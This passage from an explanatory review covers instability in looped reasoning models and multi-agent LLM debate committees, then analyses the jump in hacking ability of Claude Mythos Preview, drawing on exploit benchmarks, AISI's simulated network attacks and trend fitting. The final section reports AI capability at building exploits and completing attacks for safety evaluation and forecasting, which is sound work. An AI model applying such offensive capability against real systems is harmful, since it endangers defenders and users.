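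*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) compared the hidden states at each repetition with those at the 128th. The states settled quickly in Huginn and two other models but kept changing in Ouro. This supports the contrast between Ouro and Huginn, but a slow drift without chaos would look similar, so the claim that Ouro is chaotic depends on its exponents. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that Huginn settled. The relative change from one repetition to the next in its attention keys, which help the model find relevant tokens, fell from 0.54 to 0.014.

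The two designs differ in input injection. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that Huginn starts from a random state and reads the encoded prompt again at every repetition. Ouro gets the prompt's embeddings only at the start. A one-number example shows why this can matter. If each step halves the old state and adds the same input, x′ = 0.5x + input, every starting value approaches twice the input. Without the repeated input, a rule that shrank the state this way would lose the information about the prompt.

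Input injection alone does not guarantee stability. Blayney and colleagues found that networks with random weights remained unstable even with injection when they rescaled their hidden states the way Ouro does. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis* attributes Huginn's convergence to a close balance between the layer that injects the input and the first layer of the repeated block. One of these layers stretches differences and the other shrinks them.

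Stability affects how well a model performs when it runs more repetitions than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues cite earlier results in which extra repetitions made Ouro worse but left Huginn's performance constant or improved it. They also trained small models that differed in how much of the old state each repetition kept. Beyond the trained number of repetitions, predictions got worse when the model kept all of the old state but stayed consistent when it kept a quarter. The experiment shows that stability helps, but Blayney and colleagues did not measure whether the unstable model was chaotic.

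A looped model can also fail to settle without being chaotic. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) lists reports of orbits, steady drifts and repeating cycles in looped models. Jones also examined Huginn and found convergence and an oscillating instability, but no chaos.

Training can produce several of these behaviours in networks of the same design. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained very small networks to classify a signal as positive or negative and store the decision after the signal disappeared. Kim then increased the evidence against the stored decision to see how the networks lost it. Of ten networks that differed only in their starting weights, five lost the decision at a fold, one began to circle around it, one kept it at every signal strength tested, and three had only one resting state to begin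 with.

All ten networks had perfect accuracy, so these differences did not show up in their scores. In the networks with folds, Kim could predict from derivatives how many repetitions a decision would take, as Jones later did for soft tokens. The network that circled had no such rule. None of the networks showed period doubling. Eight of the ten reached their final type of behaviour by training step 250, long before the loss stopped falling.

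## Committees of models that argue in rounds

Some developers have several language models, or several copies of one, discuss a question before settling on an answer. Each member of this committee, usually called an agent, reads what the others wrote and replies, so text feeds back through the group. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, found that small changes could alter a committee's decision, even though its members can correct one another, which might have made it steadier than a single model.

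Committees of five agents debated 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds each. In the health scenario, for example, the options were single-payer insurance, a public option alongside private plans, and regulated coverage by several insurers. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it preferred each option, in numbers such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After the last round the agents voted privately, and the majority decided.

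### Making identical runs identical first

If two runs of a committee end differently, the cause could be a difference in the input or random variation in the software. Output from online services varies even at temperature 0 because of rounding. Shimao and colleagues therefore ran one set of committees on a single GPU of their own, with greedy decoding and deterministic settings, and confirmed that exact reruns gave identical output through all 20 rounds.

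The researchers then tested 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI, and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. Since everything else was fixed, any difference between the discussions had to come from the wording or formatting.

The discussions diverged over the rounds, and the final decision often changed. Decisions were most fragile in the scenarios on health, basic income, carbon pricing and the ranking of social media posts. In the health scenario, the discussions diverged even when only the formatting differed.

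A smaller test through an online service shows why the control matters. Six phrasings of an immigration scenario split four to two between two options. When the service ran the original wording 20 times, 45% of the runs departed from the most common decision, so the split between phrasings may not have been an effect of wording.

The controlled experiment is good evidence that committees are sensitive to wording. But even a light rephrasing changes whole tokens, so it isn't the arbitrarily small difference that a Lyapunov exponent requires.

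### How fast the discussions separate

The researchers measured the separation by averaging the five agents' preferences in each round, which gives each run one point per round. D(t) is the average distance between these points over all pairs of runs at round t. Their divergence index, λ, is the slope of a straight line fitted to ln D(t) over rounds 3 to 20, so the distance grows by a factor of about e^(17λ) over those 17 steps.

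The following values are for the health scenario, with about 20 reruns of the same prompt through online services (APIs) at temperature 0:

| Committee | Index per round | Growth over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

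The API index and the index from the researchers' own GPU use the same formula but compare different things. The API runs used identical prompts, but the service could introduce new variation at every step. In the GPU runs, only the initial wording differed. This makes the GPU results better evidence of sensitivity, though users would experience something closer to the API results.

Shimao and colleagues call the index a practical measure of instability, not proof of chaos. Their caution is justified, because even the largest growth in the table is small. By comparison, a gap in the chaotic logistic map grows fivefold in less than three steps. The committees' preferences always add up to 1, so two runs can never be more than about 1.41 apart. Over such a short range, growth in proportion to time is hard to distinguish from exponential growth. The researchers also compared the index with values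 obtained by shuffling the order of the rounds. This showed that the distance really increased over time, but any kind of increase would pass the test.

Two committees that settle on different options can produce a higher index than any in the table. Suppose that their average preferences are (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) and (0.35, 0.45, 0.20) in round 3, a distance of 0.14. By round 20 they have settled at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), a distance of 0.99. This sevenfold growth gives an index of about 0.11 if it is steady, even though both committees' preferences have stopped changing.

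### Roles, mixed models and memory

In the committees with roles, one agent chaired the discussion and the others spoke for welfare, rights, equity and security. Roles raised the index in the health scenario. In the immigration scenario, they raised it for all five models tested. But the published values for one model at temperature 0 are higher with roles in six of the 12 scenarios and lower in six. The average rises from 0.025 to 0.037, largely because of the immigration scenario.

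Using different models also raised the index in the health scenario, but the index was lower when those models were given roles too. More variety among the agents therefore doesn't always make a committee less stable.

Small differences between these values probably mean little. In the immigration scenario with roles, the index was 0.084 at temperature 0, 0.088 at 0.00001 and 0.040 at 0.0001. Sampling at such low temperatures is almost the same as greedy decoding, so much of this variation probably comes from estimating the index from 20 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, where random draws matter much more, the index was still 0.082.

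The chair had an unusually large effect. It was instructed to help the committee reach a reasoned consensus, and it changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, while each of the other agents changed less than once. When the researchers removed these instructions in the immigration scenario but kept the agent, the index fell from 0.084 to 0.030 and all 20 runs reached the same decision, though a majority typically formed in round 16 instead of round 2. Removing the instructions lowered the index in all five scenarios tested, but the effect was clear in only two.

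Shortening the agents' memory from the last 15 arguments to the last 3 also lowered the index in all four scenarios tested, though it did not always eliminate the divergence. This suggests that a difference spreads partly because agents keep rereading and answering the arguments that contain it.

The researchers also had the agents judge each scenario once, independently and without debate, on the researchers' own GPU. These decisions still varied with the wording, but often less than after a full debate, especially in the health, income and carbon-pricing scenarios. Debate therefore often magnifies the effect of wording, but not in every scenario.

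Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, found a similar mixture in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for ten rounds, describing the same strategic personality in a different format cut cooperation from 98% to 23%. Against four opponents with fixed strategies, the average effect was only 27 percentage points. Interaction between models also magnified the effect in a Claude and a Gemini model but slightly reduced it in a DeepSeek model.

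The effect may be larger partly because both players received the new description, whereas a fixed opponent's strategy stayed the same. The result is also not a sign of chaos, because changing the format shifted the average over 30 runs by a large, repeatable amount that an experimenter can predict after measuring it once.

### One changed token

In a follow-up, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for the places where a small disturbance first changes the discussion. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the health scenario and greedy decoding. The experiment had four steps:

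1. Replay one agent's turn and confirm that every token matches the original.
2. Choose a token where the logit margin is small, or one where it is large.
3. Replay the turn again, adding a small displacement to the hidden state in a late layer at that point.
4. Check whether the text changes within the next ten tokens, which counts as a branch.

Interventions produced a branch in 604 of 5,120 cases (11.8%) at low-margin tokens and in none of 2,560 at high-margin tokens. The largest displacements were as long as the hidden state, far larger than rounding would cause. Without the two largest displacement sizes, the counts were 142 of 3,840 at low-margin tokens and 0 of 1,920 at high-margin tokens.

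The direction of the displacement also mattered. The network's derivatives give the direction that reduces the margin fastest. Displacements in that direction produced branches 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for displacements of the same size in the opposite direction.

These results suggest that the local mechanism is a threshold, as with the near-ties in ordinary text generation. The agents exchange only text and the preferences stated in it, so a disturbance that changes no token has no effect after the agent's turn. In a chaotic system, a smaller disturbance takes longer to grow, but nothing resets it to zero.

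The difference between low and high margins also appeared in five other policy scenarios, where 542 of 3,640 low-margin interventions produced a branch, compared with 3 of 1,820 high-margin ones. It held for a smaller model and in a test limited to tokens that carry content, so punctuation does not explain it. But the main experiment covered only five turns of one discussion, so its thousands of interventions are not independent tests.

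A changed token doesn't always change the decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the low-margin branches to the end of round 20. The text stayed different in all 15, but only four later showed a change in preferences or the decision, and three ended with a different final decision. Sixteen continuations without a displacement reproduced the original discussion exactly. The researchers selected the branches, so 3 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. They also didn't run a single agent for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that a committee is more fragile than one model writing a long answer.

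### A threshold for the whole group

A committee can have a threshold of its own. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. In its simplest form, the agents choose between two options, and m is the share that favours the first minus the share that favours the second. From one round to the next,

m′ = tanh((J × m + h)/T)

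where J is the strength of the agents' tendency to conform, h is their initial bias and T is the amount of randomness. This is the same kind of rule as in the two-token loop described earlier. If J/T is below 1, opinions stay mixed unless the bias is strong. Above 1, even a slight majority can grow into a consensus.

With J/T = 2 and no bias, for example, a committee that starts at m = 0.01 goes to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and is near 0.96 after ten rounds. One that starts at −0.01 ends near −0.96. The gap between them nearly doubles in each of the first few rounds, much faster than in any measured committee. But both committees settle, so the rule is sensitive near an even split without being chaotic.

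In one of Okawa's experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios together. At low sampling temperatures, a modest initial preference for American shares became a consensus within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, this bias affected the group less. The change was fairly sharp but not a true phase transition, because small groups smooth it out. The model fits these results, but nobody has tested whether it explains the divergence that Shimao and colleagues measured.

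### Committees that converge

Debate often leads agents to agree. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model debate questions on which the copies initially disagreed. By the twelfth round, 94–99% of the groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the copies reconsidered alone. In shorter debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimously, the group settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

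In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) saw a similar loss of disagreement in groups of 25 agents discussing contested topics. In 98 of 108 runs, opinions ended up less varied than when the same agents worked alone. In 53 runs, every agent that took a side took the same one.

A committee can unanimously choose the first option in one run and the second option in the next. Researchers therefore have to compare repeated runs to show that a committee is stable.

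Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, fitted a rule for how opinions move. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms over five rounds, and each saw the previous answer of one neighbour. If x is an agent's list of probabilities for the possible diseases, the rule is

x′ = x − α × (x − neighbour's x) − β × (x − b)

Here α is the pull of the neighbour, and β is the pull of the anchor, a fixed opinion b that the researchers infer from the discussion. In 60–74% of runs, depending on the model, the final opinions lay within the region spanned by the three anchors.

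Under this rule, differences between runs shrink. If β is the same for all three agents, the gap between two runs' average opinions is multiplied by 1 − β each round. The fitted values of β averaged about 0.34, which would reduce the gap to about an eighth of its initial size in five rounds. That corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of about −0.42.

The evidence for the rule is limited, however. The researchers compared the anchors with the endpoints of the same runs they had used to infer them, so some agreement was likely. On runs not used for fitting, the anchors clearly improved predictions for Llama-3.1-70B, did not improve them on average for Qwen3-32B, and made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b. Even for Llama, the rule explained only 44% of the variation in how opinions changed from round to round.

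In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared repeated conversations directly. When two copies of a model debated for 20 turns, their last replies fell into a region of text-embedding space characteristic of that model, after removing the effect of the topic. They repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and these ended in similar regions. The regions are broad and mostly reflect style, so two debates can end in the same region but reach opposite conclusions.

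## The jump in hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Researchers could rerun the committees, loops and small networks described so far as often as they liked, but outsiders studying the most capable commercial models usually get only a finished version of each and a set of scores. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that only selected technology and security companies would get access until there were safeguards for its most dangerous capabilities. This programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to secure important software, and Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners.

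Hacking involves finding a flaw in a program and developing an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview showed a leap in both skills.

### The scores

In the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a "striking leap" in scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the time, no public test of exploit development was hard enough to measure the leap. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's results on three harder tests. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, and ExploitGym contains 898 in several widely used programs. In the updated SCONE-bench, models try to steal simulated money from 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency.

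| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full control of the component | 21 flaws | 0 for every other model on the standard set-up |
| ExploitGym: working exploit of the intended flaw | 157 flaws | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench: simulated money stolen | $35 million | $20 million for the next best model |

Anthropic ran its own models on the first two tests, and ExploitBench's developers checked the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps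 and never finished.

### What "seven months ahead" means

To judge whether this was more than normal progress, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into one index. Indices of this kind typically assume that a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how steeply the score rises with ability. A program looks for the values that best reproduce all the published scores. Models that took different tests then share a scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

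The next step is to fit a straight line to the index against release date. Suppose that four earlier models, released in months 0, 4, 8 and 12, have index values of 99, 110, 115 and 124. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points, which here is

index = 100 + 2 × month

The line predicts 132 for a model released in month 16. If the model scores 146 instead, then

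months ahead = (actual value − predicted value) / slope = (146 − 132) / 2 = 7

The line would not reach 146 until month 23. The earlier models all lie within 2 points of the line, so a 14-point gap is far outside the usual scatter.

The result is sensitive to how the researcher fits the line, especially with so few points. Including the new model in the fit raises the slope to 2.7 points per month and cuts the lead from seven months to about two. Starting the trend at a different date can also change the slope.

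Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The size of Mythos Preview's jump is therefore quite uncertain, but even the low end of its interval is ahead of the trend.

The jump looks less dramatic on SCONE-bench. Cheng and colleagues found that the simulated takings doubled every 1.1 months for Anthropic's models before Opus 4.5, and have doubled every 0.7 months since. At the faster rate, Mythos Preview's 75% lead over the next best model amounts to about 17 days of progress. The total depends heavily on a few valuable contracts, but the results suggest that growth had already sped up before Mythos Preview.

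### Finding flaws

The evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations together published 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If the number of flaws found is proportional to the effort spent looking, 3.6 times as much effort would explain the May figure without any improvement in the models.

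Earlier models could also find many flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. A test with the same budget for every model would show more clearly how they compare.

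### Chance, scoring and chained skills

Chance does not plausibly explain these exploit scores, although small tests can exaggerate a jump. A model that exploits none of 41 randomly sampled flaws is unlikely to have a true success rate above 7%. Mythos Preview succeeded on 51%. The difference on ExploitGym, 157 successes against 15, is also far too large to be luck.

The scoring rule probably accounts for part of the jump's size. ExploitGym gives no credit for a partial exploit, so when an exploit takes many steps, the score can rise much faster than the success rate on each step. Exact-match scoring on benchmarks has the same effect. If every exploit took ten equally difficult steps, raising the success rate per step from 66% to 84% would raise the score from 15 flaws to 157.

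ExploitBench is more informative because it gives credit for 16 achievements on the way to full control. Cheng and colleagues still found what they call a capability cliff. Other models stopped at a security barrier that Mythos Preview got past for more than half of the flaws. All-or-nothing scoring of the finished exploit can't explain this cliff, although each achievement is scored as a pass or a fail.

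AISI's simulated attack shows how gradual improvement can reach a practical threshold. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a failed step ends the attempt. An average of 16 completed steps then corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. This increase raises the chance of finishing the whole attack from about 22% to 46%. The results, zero and three completed attacks in ten attempts each, are both reasonably compatible with these chances. AISI's data therefore don't imply a sudden change in any underlying skill.

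An attacker, however, cares about finishing the attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it doesn't show whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

### Release gaps, size and training

A long wait between releases can make ordinary progress look abrupt. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's first model above its smaller Flash class in over seven months. The model scored 53 on a general index, 23 points above the previous model of that kind but only 12 above Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had already scored 41. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, so the jump within Google's own series did not put the company ahead of all its competitors.

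This explanation doesn't work well for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI compared the model with a trend over time, so a model that arrived late but was on the trend line would have no lead. The wait between models was also short. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, only two months before Mythos Preview, and was itself a notable jump.

The effects of more computing power and better training are harder to separate. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that the model fits the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time elapsed, but that the renewed ability to increase size is effectively a break in the trend. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026), Anthropic attributes the jump to general improvements in reasoning and understanding code rather than to training aimed at hacking. Both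 accounts could be right, since a larger model may improve in all these areas at once.

Outsiders tested two versions of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, an early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Epoch AI also reports that the April version completed AISI's second simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The model had failed to complete that attack in AISI's first evaluation, which suggests that AISI had the early checkpoint then. If both versions have the same number of weights, size alone can't explain the difference, so later training must have contributed. Two versions are too few to show whether the ability rose smoothly or suddenly.

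In October, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon similarly scored above the trend of the company's internal index. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of AI research, but found no significant acceleration overall. In November, however, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

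Both statements can be true if AI speeds up some tasks without yet changing the overall pace, or if its contribution grew during the autumn. Outsiders would need figures for computing power and comparisons between training methods to check either company's explanation.

### Later models on the same tests

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. On an internal Anthropic test in which models look for flaws and try to exploit them, Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80% of cases, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Opus 4.8.

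Mythos 5 was therefore slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. This makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation for Mythos Preview's jump, unless Mythos 5 was developed from the same run.

### Why one model can't show sensitive dependence

A single released model's distance from a trend can't show whether a tiny change in training would have led to a different result, because there is no nearly identical model to compare it with. The early and April versions can't provide that comparison because they are the same model at two stages of development.

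Repeated training runs would provide the most direct evidence, but training a frontier model several times is extremely expensive. A developer could instead repeat the training of smaller versions, or copy the large model late in training and run a short twin experiment like that of Kwok and colleagues.

Testing more checkpoints would show when the ability appeared. If the success rate on each step rose steadily while the number of completed attacks jumped, chaining would be the likely cause. A sudden rise in the success rate on one step would point to a threshold in the skill that step requires.

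Success rates for individual flaws would help too. Epoch AI estimates that about 584 of ExploitGym's flaws can be exploited, so Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27% of those. If it has a 27% chance on each flaw, eight independent attempts would exploit about 92% of them. If it always succeeds on the same 157 and never on the others, more attempts add nothing. Both cases give the same published score, but the first is far more dangerous to anyone defending against repeated attacks.

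### Planning for the next jump

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict a larger model's overall loss quite well but can't reliably predict which specific abilities it will have. Being able to predict the loss encourages developers to invest in a larger model, but they may discover a harmful ability only after training the model, or even after releasing it.

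The right precautions depend on the cause of the jump. If it comes from more computing power, developers can schedule tests before each large increase. If it comes from a better training method, rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power would not cover it, so developers also need to test during training. The timing of tests matters because anyone who based a safety decision on the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have underestimated the model that partners received.

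If the danger comes from chaining steps, developers can get a warning from success rates on the separate steps before any model completes an attack. If outcomes vary widely between random seeds, a reassuring test of one model is weak evidence about another trained with the same recipe. If training magnified tiny differences exponentially, more precise forecasts would help very little, and developers would have to test every model and keep a large safety margin.

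A safety margin makes sense even without knowing what caused the jump. Suppose the trend reaches a dangerous level in 12 months. If a model can be 7 months ahead of the trend, safeguards have to be ready in 5 months. If it can be 13 months ahead, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, they should have been ready a month ago.

Planners also need tests that the next model won't immediately max out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests people first used to compare them, which hid much of the difference. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its simulated networks, because undefended ones will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the strongest models.
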